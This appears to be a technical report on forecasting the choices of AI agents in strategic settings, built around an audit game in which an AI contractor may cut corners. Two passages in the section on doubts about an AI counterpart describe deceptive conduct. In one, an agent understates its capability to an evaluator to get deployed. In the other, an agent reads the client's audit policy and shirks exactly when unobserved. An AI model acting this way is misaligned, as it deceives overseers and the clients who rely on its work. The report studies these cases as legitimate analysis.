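# Forecasting the choices of strategic AI agents without assuming equilibrium or common knowledge

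## The forecasting task and what equilibrium theory assumes

A client hires an AI contractor to write software. When the work arrives, the client can trust it or pay for an audit. The better choice depends on whether the contractor did the job as agreed or cut corners, which the client cannot observe directly. The client also doesn't know the contractor's goals, because the firm that supplies the agent keeps the agent's instructions private. The contractor may have decided how carefully to work based partly on how likely it thought an audit was. Before deciding whether to audit, the client needs to forecast the probability that the contractor cut corners.

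People and automated systems face versions of this problem whenever they bargain with, bid against or buy from an AI agent. In this report, that agent is the counterpart, a term that covers the model together with its prompt, its tools and the code that controls it. The forecaster is the person or system that predicts the counterpart's choice and acts on the prediction.

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do, offers the Nash equilibrium as its standard answer. The equilibrium yields a numerical forecast without any record of the counterpart's past behaviour, but it requires assumptions about what the two sides know of each other. A forecaster dealing with an AI agent often has no grounds for those assumptions.

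### Games, best responses and equilibrium

In game theory, a game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. The number measures how much the player wants the resulting outcome, so it need not be money. In the simplest games, players choose without seeing each other's choices.

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given a belief about what the other side will do. If u(a, b) is a player's payoff when it plays a and the other side plays b, and π(b) is the probability the player assigns to b, then the best response is the action a that maximises the sum of π(b) × u(a, b) over every b.

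A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's actions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, state that in a mixed-strategy equilibrium, every action a player uses with positive probability must be a best response to what the others do. A player who mixes two actions must therefore be indifferent between them, and computing equilibria relies mainly on this indifference.

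Theorists disagree about what the probabilities in a mixed strategy mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes the traditional reading, in which the player consults a randomising device, and another in which the probabilities are the shares of a large population that take each action. On a third view, the player has settled on one action and the probabilities express the other side's uncertainty about which one. This view suits a forecaster because a forecast also expresses uncertainty about which action the player will take.

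### The audit game

The client's problem becomes a game once it has payoffs. In each cell the client's payoff comes first and the contractor's second.

| | Contractor complies | Contractor cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Client trusts | 4, 2 | 0, g |
| Client audits | 3, 2 | 2, 0 |

When the contractor does honest work, the client gets 4 points if it trusts the contractor and 3 if it audits. When the contractor cuts corners, the client gets 0 if it trusts and 2 if it audits. The contractor gets 2 for honest work whether or not the client audits. For cutting corners, it gets g if the client trusts and 0 if the client audits, where g is 5 for now. Games with this structure are called inspection games.

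No pair of definite actions is an equilibrium here. If the client trusts, the contractor does better to cut corners; if the contractor cuts corners, the client does better to audit; an audit makes compliance the better choice, and compliance makes trust the better choice, which is where the circle began. Any equilibrium must therefore be mixed. Let p be the probability that the contractor cuts corners and q the probability that the client audits. The client's expected payoffs are

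- trust: 4(1 − p) + 0 × p = 4 − 4p
- audit: 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p

and these are equal when p = 1/3. The contractor gets 2 from complying and g(1 − q) from cutting corners, which are equal when q = 1 − 2/g. With g = 5 that is 0.6. So in the game's only equilibrium the contractor cuts corners with probability 1/3 and the client audits with probability 0.6.

The contractor's equilibrium rate of corner-cutting depends only on the client's payoffs. If g rises to 8, undetected corner-cutting becomes far more tempting, but the equilibrium probability of cutting is still 1/3, while the audit rate rises to 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. If instead the client's payoffs from auditing fall by half a point, from 3 or 2 to 2.5 or 1.5, the equilibrium probability of cutting jumps to 1/2, even though the contractor's incentives are unchanged. Most people would first guess the opposite in both cases. Spengler (2014), in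 a doctoral thesis on corruption, derived an even odder result for an inspector who faces two potential accomplices, an official and a corrupt client. In the mixed equilibrium, higher penalties on the corrupt client raise the probability of corruption.

These results are mathematically correct, but they may not describe a particular contractor, because they depend on the client adjusting its audit rate in response to g and on the contractor knowing that it has done so. A contractor that doesn't know how the client sets its audit rate has no reason to behave as if the rate were 0.6 or 0.75.

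The client's decision rule requires none of this. Auditing is worth 3 − p and trusting is worth 4 − 4p, where p is the probability of corner-cutting, so the client should audit whenever it puts p above 1/3, however it arrived at that estimate. If it puts p at 0.1, trusting is worth 3.6 and auditing 2.9; at 0.6, trusting is worth 1.6 and auditing 2.4. Kadane and Larkey argued against Harsanyi in 1982 that such an opinion about the opponent's behaviour is all a player needs. The equilibrium forecast is exactly 1/3, so a client that believes it expects 2.67 from either action and has no reason to prefer one.

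A client that announces its audit rate in advance still needs to know what the contractor wants, and it also has to make the contractor believe the announcement. If the client could commit to a rate slightly above 0.6, a contractor with g = 5 would do best to comply, and the client would earn about 3.4 instead of 2.67. But the rate needed to deter cutting corners depends on g. An announced rate of 0.65 fails against a contractor with g = 8, because cutting corners is then worth 8 × 0.35 = 2.8, compared with 2 for compliance.

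### What would justify the equilibrium forecast

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) showed in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* that equilibrium between two players requires less than common knowledge, although many textbooks and papers have described equilibrium as resting on it. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Mutual knowledge requires only that each player knows it. Aumann and Brandenburger count a player as knowing something when the player gives it probability 1, and they call a player's probabilities for the other side's actions its conjecture. Their theorem for two players is that if the payoff functions, the rationality of both players and both conjectures are mutually known, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

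In the audit game, for example, suppose the contractor expects an audit with probability 0.5 and the client knows this. The contractor's expected payoff is then 2.5 from cutting corners and 2 from complying. If the client knows these payoffs and knows that the contractor maximises, it must be certain that the contractor will cut corners. But the contractor also knows the client's conjecture, and knows that a rational client that is certain of corner-cutting will audit. So the contractor should have expected an audit with probability 1, not 0.5. Every pair of conjectures except 1/3 and 0.6 leads to a similar contradiction.

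Two features of the theorem limit its use for forecasting. First, its equilibrium is one of beliefs. Each player takes a single definite action, and the result does not imply that contractors cut corners in a third of cases. Second, the theorem takes the players' conjectures as premises, so it applies only if the client already has a forecast and the contractor already knows what it is. A client with no idea what to expect therefore cannot get a forecast from the theorem, which only tests whether forecasts known to both sides are consistent with each other.

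Aumann and Brandenburger ask when one player could know another's conjecture, and they give the example of a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has about how customers bargain, though they say they do not want to make too much of it. The nearest equivalent for the client would be published figures, read by both sides, on how often this make of contractor cuts corners and how often clients audit it. Such figures are worth having where they exist, but the forecast then comes from them and not from equilibrium theory.

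Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem for three or more players has much stronger conditions. It still requires mutual knowledge of the payoffs and of rationality, but the conjectures must now be common knowledge and the players must have a common prior. A common prior means that all the players' beliefs come from one shared probability distribution and differ only because of private information.

One of their examples shows how players without a common prior can depart from equilibrium even when their payoffs, rationality and conjectures are all common knowledge. Two players each show a coin, one hoping for a match and the other for a mismatch. A third player can take a sure 2 points or a bet that pays 3 if the coins match and nothing if they differ. Everyone agrees that each coin on its own is equally likely to be heads or tails, but the third player thinks the coins have a three in four chance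 of matching. He therefore expects 2.25 points from the bet and takes it. In equilibrium the coins are independent, so the bet is worth only 1.5 points and he should take the sure 2. A client dealing with two AI agents built on the same model could easily hold a similar belief, since it has reason to expect their choices to be correlated.

The common prior has a longer history in games where players do not know each other's payoffs. John Harsanyi's papers of 1967–68 gave the standard treatment, the Bayesian game. In our example, the client might not know whether a contractor has g = 5 or g = 1, and corner-cutting never pays for a contractor with g = 1. Harsanyi's method assumes that chance draws the contractor's g, that only the contractor sees it, and that both sides know the odds of the draw. If half of all contractors have g = 5, then in equilibrium those contractors cut corners with probability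 2/3 and the others never do, so the overall rate is again 1/3. If only a fifth have g = 5, those contractors always cut corners, the client trusts every contractor, and the forecast is 0.2. The method makes it possible to calculate a forecast when the client doesn't know the contractor's payoffs, but the client needs to know the odds, and the contractor needs to know which odds the client is using.

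Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions are sufficient for equilibrium but not necessary. As they note, players can reach an equilibrium by accident while knowing very little. But the theorems do need every condition, and Aumann and Brandenburger give examples in which the conclusion fails when any one is dropped.

### What rationality alone yields

A forecaster who cannot vouch for the conjectures could assume only that the players are rational, and perhaps that their rationality is common knowledge. In separate 1984 papers, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce concluded that under common knowledge of rationality, players choose rationalizable actions. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what the other side will do, where that belief gives weight only to actions that are themselves best responses to some belief, and so on.

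In two-player games, we can find the rationalizable actions by deletion. We delete every action that is worse than some other action or mixture of actions, whatever the other player does, then repeat this on the smaller game until there is nothing left to delete. With some payoffs, this gives a precise forecast. If g is 1.5, complying (2) is better for the contractor than cutting corners (1.5 or 0) whatever the client does, so we delete cutting corners. Trusting (4) is then better for the client than auditing (3), so we delete auditing too. The client can forecast with certainty that the contractor will comply, without a theory of what the contractor expects.

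With g = 5 the procedure eliminates no actions, because each action is a best response to some belief and so no mixture can strictly dominate it. Complying is a best response for the contractor if it expects an audit with probability at least 0.6, and cutting corners is a best response if that probability is at most 0.6. The client's best response likewise switches between trusting and auditing at p = 1/3. A chain of reasons supports each choice. For example, the contractor cuts corners because it expects trust, and it expects trust because it thinks the client expects compliance. It thinks this because it supposes the client believes that the contractor fears an audit, which the contractor might do if it thought the client expected corner-cutting. All four combinations of actions are rationalizable, and so is every forecast from 0 to 1.

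Common knowledge of rationality is thus not enough for equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is not required either, since players with correct beliefs about each other's actions can be in equilibrium while doubting each other's rationality. Equilibrium differs from rationalizability in requiring players' beliefs to be correct. The entry also raises the problem of how players could come to hold correct beliefs when they choose without seeing each other's choices. One reply is that shared history or culture supplies these beliefs, and it is strongest for games in which the players want to coordinate.

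### Doubts about an AI counterpart

Both the equilibrium calculation and the deletion procedure need the agents' payoffs. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that developers attach system prompts, generally hidden, to what a user types, and that training does not guarantee which goals result. They compare the designer's problem to writing a complete contract, because no reward covers every contingency, and conclude that even when agents optimise, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing." The scaffolding, meaning the prompts, control logic and fallback rules that turn a language model into an agent, is another source of behaviour. If the control code submits whatever exists when the time limit runs out, the contractor will sometimes deliver poor work for reasons unrelated to its payoffs.

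A single payoff function may also not describe such an agent. Hadfield and Koh cite several experiments in which language models behaved much like maximisers of expected utility, but also later work that disputes whether the models' preferences are stable. An agent's preferences might also change during play, because its operators reprogram it or because it alters them itself. Some of the evidence comes from older models, such as the score they report for GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, which did 33% better than guessing on tests of strategic economic reasoning. They warn that findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

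Strict rationality is a high standard. Wright and Leyton-Brown observe that nobody knows the equilibrium strategy for chess. Behavioural game theorists have weaker models, including logit response, in which better actions are more likely but not certain, and level-k, in which a player reasons only a few steps about the other side. Later AI models may well come closer to strict rationality, but that would help with only one of Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions. A flawless maximiser with a hidden objective and a private estimate of the audit rate still need not be in equilibrium with the client.

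The condition on conjectures is harder to defend than the one on rationality. According to Hadfield and Koh, there is relatively little research on whether AI systems hold stable beliefs, or on what, if anything, they believe about the beliefs of others. A counterpart may also have a wrong model of the forecaster. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) describes such a case. A human evaluator can see how capable an AI agent is and will deploy it only if it reports its capability honestly. The agent wants to be deployed, but it wrongly believes that the evaluator is testing for dangerous capabilities, sees only its report, and will deploy it if it looks weak.

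Honest reporting is part of an equilibrium in the real game, while always reporting low capability is part of an equilibrium in the game the agent imagines. The natural prediction is that a highly capable agent hides its capability and the evaluator, who can see that the report is false, refuses to deploy the agent. That outcome is not an equilibrium of either game. No common prior can fix this, because the agent is certain of the wrong game and a shared prior would have to give the real one probability zero. Foxabbott and colleagues add that one can still define a Nash equilibrium for the combined situation, but it allows the agent to expect behaviour from the evaluator that would be irrational given the beliefs the agent attributes to her.

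A different problem arises when the counterpart's model of the forecaster is too good. Hadfield and Koh describe agents that read each other's source code, or that act on a prediction of what the other will do. Suppose the client's audit policy is a program and the contractor can run a copy of it. The contractor will then cut corners exactly when the client isn't going to audit. Trusting earns the client 0 and auditing earns 3, so the client should always audit, even if contractors in general cut corners only one time in ten. The one-third rule fails here because it uses the same p for both actions, while with this contractor p is 1 if the client trusts and 0 if it audits.

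Many games, unlike the audit game, have several equilibria. Suppose the client and the contractor must each pick one of two file formats. Both get 2 if they both pick the first, 1 if they both pick the second, and nothing if they differ. Both picking the first is an equilibrium, and so is both picking the second. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each picks the first format with probability 1/3. The probability that the contractor picks the first format is therefore 1, 0 or 1/3, depending on which equilibrium the forecaster selects, and the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to prefer one. People often settle such choices by convention. To use convention to forecast an AI agent's choice, a forecaster needs evidence about which conventions that particular agent's training and prompt have given it.

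## Building a forecast from the counterpart's options, aims and beliefs

A client that cannot rely on equilibrium still needs a probability that the contractor cut corners. It can list what the contractor could do, put probabilities on what the contractor wants and expects, and use these to calculate how likely the contractor is to choose each option. A well-known argument in 1982 was about whether a player in a game should rely on personal probabilities of this kind.

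### The dispute of 1982

In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued for assigning probabilities to an opponent's moves. They treated a probability as a person's degree of belief, which can be about any uncertain event. As Levi (1998) summarises their position in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, a player should maximise expected utility given its own probabilities for the other players' moves, and no norm of rationality prescribes how it should arrive at them. It should use all the evidence it has about how the others have behaved and are likely to behave. Rational players who follow this advice need not end up in a Nash equilibrium.

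Harsanyi objected in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that a player who ignores game theory throws away information about its opponents if it knows that all the players expect each other to be rational. The theory's solution concepts try to state mathematically what rational action is in such a game. Harsanyi added that the theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect complete rationality from each other.

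According to Levi, Kadane and Larkey answer that the other players' rationality is an empirical question, as are their goals, their beliefs, and whether they think you are rational. In a longer 1983 paper, *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts*, they argued that researchers often confuse claims about how people should decide with claims about how they do, and that poor methods of validating models perpetuate the confusion. Roth and Schoumaker (1983) revisited the exchange in *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* and briefly discussed some relevant empirical results.

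Harsanyi is right that a client should use what it knows about the contractor's rationality. That knowledge determines the forecast if g is 1.5, but it rules out nothing if g is 5, and the client then needs a further premise to reach the equilibrium forecast of 1/3. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, showed that a common prior is enough when it is also common knowledge that every player maximises expected utility, since the players' choices then form a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, it is as if a chance device privately suggested an action to each player, and no player could gain by deviating while the others followed their suggestions.

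The audit game has only one correlated equilibrium. Let w and x be the probabilities that the client trusts while the contractor complies or cuts corners, and let y and z be the corresponding probabilities when the client audits. With g = 5, the conditions for following each suggestion are

- client, on "trust": w ≥ 2x
- client, on "audit": 2z ≥ y
- contractor, on "comply": 2y ≥ 3w
- contractor, on "cut corners": 3x ≥ 2z

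Together the four inequalities give w ≥ 2x ≥ 4z/3 ≥ 2y/3 ≥ w, so all four must hold with equality, and the probability of corner-cutting, x + z, is 1/3. A client that accepts Aumann's premises must therefore forecast 1/3.

Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, tried to answer some of Kadane and Larkey's criticisms without assuming a common prior. They imagine an outside observer who bets with all the players, and they call an outcome jointly coherent if it does not give the observer a riskless profit at the players' expense. They prove that an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. All four outcomes of the audit game are jointly coherent, so the criterion doesn't help the client predict which one will happen. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* (1992) extends the approach to players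 with private information by supposing that they learn each other's probabilities and utilities from the gambles they accept, but a client whose contractor keeps its instructions private has no such gambles to learn from.

### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis, which dates from 2009, tries to provide a method for forming the probabilities, which Kadane and Larkey did not supply. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes it as solving the problem from the opponent's side while putting subjective distributions on everything the analyst doesn't know. For a forecaster, the steps are as follows.

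1. List the actions open to the counterpart.
2. Put a probability distribution on its utilities, meaning how much it values each outcome.
3. Put another distribution on its beliefs about what the forecaster will do.
4. Draw one set of utilities and one set of beliefs at random, and find the best action for a counterpart that has them.
5. Repeat the draw many times. The share of draws in which an action comes out best is its forecast probability.
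6. Choose the forecaster's own best action against that forecast.

In symbols, let d be the forecaster's action and a the counterpart's. U(d, a) is the counterpart's utility and Π(d) is the probability the counterpart gives to d. Both are random quantities, because the forecaster is unsure of them. If the two sides move without seeing each other's choices, then

- A* = the action a that maximises Σ_d Π(d) × U(d, a)
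- p(a) = Pr(A* = a) ≈ (draws in which a is best) / (all draws)
- d* = the action d that maximises Σ_a p(a) × u(d, a)

where u is the forecaster's own utility. The counterpart's best action A* is random only because U and Π are. If the result of a pair of actions is also uncertain, for instance because an audit can miss shoddy work, then u and U become expected utilities. The forecaster then also needs a distribution for the odds the counterpart assigns to each result.

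### The audit game by judgement alone

The contractor still cuts corners when q is below 1 − 2/g, but q is now the contractor's own estimate of the chance of an audit.

Suppose the client knows only that g is somewhere between 2 and 8, and has no idea what the contractor expects. It might draw g uniformly from 2 to 8 and q uniformly from 0 to 1. If it draws g = 6 and q = 0.3, cutting corners is worth 4.2 and the contractor cuts. If it draws g = 3 and q = 0.5, cutting corners is worth 1.5 and the contractor complies. Ten thousand draws would give the forecast to within about one percentage point. In this case, we can also calculate it exactly, as the average of 1 − 2/g over the range of g:

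p = 1 − (2/6) × ln(8/2) = 0.54

The client should audit, since auditing is worth 2.46 and trusting 1.85.

Now suppose the client thinks the contractor considers an audit more likely than not, and draws q uniformly from 0.5 to 1. A contractor with g below 4 never cuts corners. One with a higher g does so with probability 1 − 4/g, so

p = (1/6) × (4 − 4 ln 2) = 0.20

and the client should trust, for 3.18 against 2.80. Its opinion of what the contractor stands to gain is the same in both calculations. The table adds three variations.

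| Range of g | Range of q | Forecast of corner-cutting | Audit | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | 0 to 1 | 0.54 | 2.46 | 1.85 |
| 2 to 8 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.20 | 2.80 | 3.18 |
| 2 to 8 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.87 | 2.13 | 0.52 |
| 2 to 5 | 0 to 1 | 0.39 | 2.61 | 2.44 |
| 5 to 8 | 0 to 1 | 0.69 | 2.31 | 1.25 |

Restricting g to the lower or upper half of its range moves the forecast to 0.39 or 0.69, and the client audits either way. Doing the same to q moves the forecast to 0.20 or 0.87 and changes the decision. If g stays between 2 and 8 and only the lower bound of q rises, the client switches from auditing to trusting when that bound passes about 0.35. The client would therefore learn more by finding out what the contractor has been told about audits than by refining its estimate of g.

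The draws also assume that g and q are independent, which may be wrong. Firms whose agents gain most from cutting corners may also expect the most audits. If q rises in step with g, from 0 when g is 2 to 1 when g is 8, the forecast is 0.67 instead of 0.54, even though the individual distributions of g and q are unchanged.

With the same opinion about g, Harsanyi's method gives a different forecast. If both sides know that g is uniform from 2 to 8, in equilibrium the client audits with probability 2/3 and contractors with g above 6 cut corners, so the forecast probability of corner-cutting is 1/3. Banks and colleagues cite work in which adversarial risk analysis gave more robust recommendations than equilibrium methods, because the equilibrium calculations used single estimates of the attacker's judgements. That advantage doesn't extend to mistakes about q. The equilibrium calculation derives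 q from the game, while the judgement-based forecast takes it from the client.

### Beliefs about beliefs

The distribution for q is hard to assess because q is the contractor's belief about the client. To assess it, the client has to consider how the contractor sees the client's decision, which depends on what the contractor thinks the client expects, and so on without end. Banks and colleagues let the forecaster repeat the analysis one level down. She models the counterpart's model of her instead of assessing Π directly, using distributions for the utilities, outcome probabilities and expectations that the counterpart attributes to her. Each extra level replaces one distribution with three that are harder to think about.

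They suggest that the forecaster stop where her information runs out and use a non-informative distribution there, such as a uniform one. The result depends on the level at which she stops. In the first calculation above, the client put a uniform distribution on q and got 0.54. Suppose instead that the client goes one level further and assumes the contractor knows that the client audits when its forecast of corner-cutting is above 1/3, but doesn't know the forecast and treats it as uniform from 0 to 1. The contractor then expects an audit with probability 2/3 and cuts corners only if g is above 6, so the client's forecast is 1/3. This matches the equilibrium forecast only by coincidence. If g ran from 2 to 10, the same reasoning would give 0.5, while the equilibrium forecast would still be 1/3.

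A forecaster can also fix the depth of reasoning in advance. Banks and colleagues report that people rarely reason beyond the second level except in highly structured games such as chess. This evidence is about people and does not establish the right depth for an AI agent. Camacho, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2025), in *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games*, assume that the attacker maximises expected utility but treats the defender as non-strategic. They can therefore put a distribution directly on the attacker's beliefs about the defender.

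A forecaster can also suppose that the counterpart looks for an equilibrium, work out the equilibrium of the game as the counterpart sees it, and then choose her best response. Say the client believes that the contractor is an equilibrium player who underestimates the client's payoffs from auditing by half a point. In the game the contractor imagines, the equilibrium rate of corner-cutting is 1/2, so the client should forecast 1/2 and audit, for an expected payoff of 2.5 instead of the 2 she would get from not auditing. The client is using equilibrium theory as a hypothesis about how the contractor thinks, and she doesn't have to share the contractor's view of the game.

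Nau and McCardle argue that if people's ordinary probabilities are vague, results that depend on infinite hierarchies of exact probabilities lose credibility. This is a reason not to model many levels of beliefs about beliefs. The client's range for q was already vague, and a third or fourth level would mostly add guesses.

### When the counterpart sees the first move

The regress disappears if the counterpart observes the forecaster's action before choosing its own. It then has no need to guess, and the forecaster needs a separate forecast for each action she might take:

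- p(a | d) = Pr(a is the action that maximises U(d, a))
- d* = the action d that maximises Σ_a p(a | d) × u(d, a)

Suppose the client can publish a binding audit rate r, which the contractor reads and believes. The contractor cuts corners if g is above 2/(1 − r). With g uniform from 2 to 8, the probability of cutting corners is (8 − 2/(1 − r))/6 for rates up to 0.75, and 0 for higher rates. At a rate of 0.6, half of contractors cut corners and the client earns 2.3. The best rate is 0.75, which deters all contractors and earns the client 3.25, compared with 2.46 for auditing in the original game. The client no longer has to estimate what the contractor expects, which was the input that changed its decision before.

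Banks and colleagues prove that when the forecaster moves first in this way, adversarial risk analysis and Harsanyi's Bayesian equilibrium lead the forecaster to the same action. Each random draw of the counterpart's utilities and outcome probabilities corresponds to one of Harsanyi's types, and the forecaster's distribution corresponds to the common prior. When both sides move at once, the two methods can disagree, because the counterpart's beliefs about the forecaster then matter. Harsanyi's method derives those beliefs from the common prior, whereas in adversarial risk analysis the forecaster has to judge them.

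### Does decomposing the judgement help?

Asking people directly for a probability is much less work. Kadane, Levi and colleagues (2011), in *Elicitation for games*, argue that eliciting probabilities for an opponent's moves is no different from eliciting them for any other uncertain event. Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, suspected that direct questions lead people to neglect the opponent's intentions, and tested the alternative in a laboratory in April 2019.

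In one experiment, 96 people forecast three decisions over the next 30 days: whether Theresa May would call an election, whether Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a cannabis-based drink, and whether Rafael Nadal would enter a hard-court competition. Their pay depended partly on their accuracy. For each question, participants first estimated the probability that the person would act. They then estimated the lowest chance of success at which that person would be willing to act, and the chance of success the person actually had. Finally, they estimated the probability of action again.

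If success is worth 1, failure 0 and doing nothing v, then v is also the lowest acceptable chance of success. A strict maximiser acts when the actual chance of success, s, is above v. The contractor's choice has the same form. Complying is the safe option, v is 2/g, and s is 1 − q, the chance of escaping an audit.

Gomez and colleagues combined the two estimates in four ways. With v = 0.4 and s = 0.6, the formulas give:

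- strict maximisation, which predicts action whenever s is above v: 1
- adversarial risk analysis, which adds normally distributed uncertainty about s − v with standard deviation σ, so that the forecast is Φ((s − v)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution: 0.84 if σ is 0.2
- a ratio rule, s/(s + v): 0.60
- a logit rule, e^s/(e^s + e^v): 0.55

(The paper prints σ² where the standard formula has σ.) The researchers set the uncertainty of the two estimates from each participant's rating of their own knowledge of the subject, rather than asking participants how unsure they were.

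About 30% of the direct forecasts contradicted the forecaster's own component estimates, for example by calling action unlikely when s was above v. Gomez and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better and a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. Strict maximisation did worse than direct judgement, while the other three methods did better on average, with no major difference between them. But about half of the recomposed forecasts scored worse than 0.25, and the methods seemed to help the weaker forecasters and harm the best ones. Averaging the recomposed forecasts of participants who were consistent on all three questions gave a score of 0.194, although averaging usually improves forecasts by itself.

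It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from thinking about the adversary. With inputs between 0 and 1, the logit rule can only produce forecasts between 0.27 and 0.73, so it protects a bad forecaster from large errors even if the estimates carry no information. Moving the direct forecasts part of the way towards 0.5 might have done as well, but the experiment did not test this. The 288 direct forecasts covered only three events, all of them decisions by public figures. Gomez and colleagues also suggest active role-playing as an alternative for future experiments, since it did well against both game theory and unaided judgement in earlier studies.

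The second round of direct forecasts is somewhat more encouraging. After the exercise, 69% of participants left their forecasts unchanged, but the forecasts that did change improved their Brier score by 0.05 on average. It therefore seems worth estimating the components before settling on a probability, even for a forecaster who doesn't intend to use the formulas.

### Larger games

The calculation is quick when each side has two actions, but with many stages or a continuous range of actions, the forecaster has to solve the counterpart's problem again for every draw and then solve her own. Camacho and colleagues reduce this work with augmented probability simulation. For the defender's problem, they sample her action, the attacker's action and the outcome together, weighting each combination by the defender's utility. The frequency of each defence in the sample is then proportional to its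 expected utility, so the most frequent defence is the best one.

The method requires positive utilities, so in the audit game with the 0.54 forecast we could add a point to every payoff. The sampler would then pick auditing about 55% of the time and trusting 45%, so the client should audit. Camacho and colleagues apply the method to security games in general and illustrate it with a disinformation war. The method makes larger problems tractable, but its forecasts still depend on the distributions the analyst supplies.

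### Objections to the method

Critics of the subjective approach often ask where the prior on the opponent's moves comes from. Kadane and colleagues reply that one elicits it like any other probability, for example by asking which bets a person would accept. A client can always produce a number this way, but it may not be accurate. The forecasts of 0.54 and 0.20 came from two ranges for q that a reasonable client might find equally plausible. The equilibrium forecast avoids this choice only by assuming that the contractor's beliefs about the client fit the equilibrium, which is also an opinion about q. A client that can't choose between the ranges could average the two forecasts, which gives 0.37 and narrowly favours an audit.

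Banks and colleagues concede that every version of the analysis takes significant effort, but a standard equilibrium analysis also needs both sides' utilities and outcome probabilities. The forecaster can save some effort by ruling out actions early. If the highest utility she thinks an action could give the counterpart is below the lowest utility she thinks some other action could give it, whatever she does herself, then the first action gets probability zero. For example, a client that is sure g is below 2 can forecast compliance without any opinion about q. This is one way to use the information about rationality that Harsanyi accused Kadane and Larkey of discarding.

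The counterpart also may not maximise expected utility. Banks and colleagues say the forecaster can then use another decision rule in the fourth step, or spread her probability over several rules. Suppose the client thinks three cases are equally likely. In the first, the contractor is an equilibrium player that cuts corners with probability 1/3. In the second, it is an expected-utility maximiser with unknown beliefs, and the forecast is 0.54. In the third, it does no strategic reasoning and delivers poor work one time in ten, when its control code hits a time limit. The combined forecast is 0.32, so the client should trust the contractor, though by a margin of only 0.03.

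## Choosing how rational to assume the counterpart is

In the previous section's simulations, the contractor took the better action every time, however small the advantage. The forecaster can replace this rule with one that assumes less rationality. Behavioural game theory, the study of how people actually play games, offers several. In some, players depart from equilibrium because they make random errors, and in others because they reason only shallowly about the other side. Each rule has at least one parameter that the forecaster must estimate, and most published estimates come from experiments on people.

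### Logit response

Under strict maximisation, a contractor with g = 5 that expects an audit with probability 0.59 always cuts corners, and one that expects 0.61 never does. Logit response replaces this jump with a smooth curve. If U(a) is the expected payoff of action a given the contractor's beliefs, then

P(a) = exp(λ × U(a)) / Σ_b exp(λ × U(b))

where λ, the precision, is zero or more. At λ = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches exact best response. With two actions, only the difference between their payoffs matters:

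P(cut) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × (U(cut) − U(comply))))

For a contractor that expects audits half the time, cutting corners is worth 0.5 points more than complying, so it cuts corners with probability 0.62 at precision 1 and 0.88 at precision 4. If g rises to 8, the advantage grows to 2 points and the forecast at precision 1 increases to 0.88, while the equilibrium forecast stays at 1/3.

The client has to estimate both the precision and the contractor's belief about audits, but a record of one game cannot separate them. Suppose the contractor cut corners on seven of its last ten jobs. The best-fitting precision is ln(7/3) divided by the payoff difference. This is 1.7 if the contractor expects audits half the time and 0.56 if it expects them 30% of the time.

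Precision also depends on the units of the payoffs. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) points out that multiplying all the payoffs by some number divides the fitted precision by the same number. If we rewrote each point in the audit game as 100 cents, a precision of 4 would become 0.04 with no change in behaviour. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) gives estimates of 4 to 16 for people when payoffs run from 0 to 1. The contractor's payoffs run from 0 to 5, so the range becomes 0.8 to 3.2. With precision in that range, a contractor that expects audits half the time cuts corners with probability 0.60 to 0.83.

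Some of a language model's randomness comes from its temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks something other than the most likely next word. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to infer which of two boxes a ball came from, given the ball's colour. The fitted precision was 8.93 at temperature 1, 13.25 at 0.5 and infinite at 0. That task had no opponent, but *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures* warns that in games, too, the fitted number reflects both the model's preferences and its supplier's settings. A precision estimated at one temperature may therefore be wrong for the same model at another.

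### Quantal response equilibrium

In 1995, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey combined logit response with an equilibrium condition. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player makes a logit response to the other's actual choice probabilities, so the forecaster no longer has to estimate the contractor's belief separately. If p is the probability of corner-cutting and q the probability of an audit, the audit game with g = 5 gives

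- p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × (3 − 5q)))
- q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × (3p − 1)))

Here 3 − 5q is the contractor's gain from cutting corners instead of complying, and 3p − 1 is the client's gain from auditing instead of trusting. The solution is p = 0.49 and q = 0.61 at precision 1, and p = 0.38 and q = 0.63 at precision 4. As precision grows, the two probabilities approach the Nash values of 1/3 and 0.6.

*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) fits this model and several others to language models' choices. Its solver starts both probabilities at 0.5 and repeatedly moves each one halfway towards its logit response. In the audit game, this converges at precision 1, but at precision 4 the probabilities cycle instead. A safer method is to substitute the second equation into the first and search for the p at which both sides are equal. There is only one, because the right-hand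 side falls as p rises.

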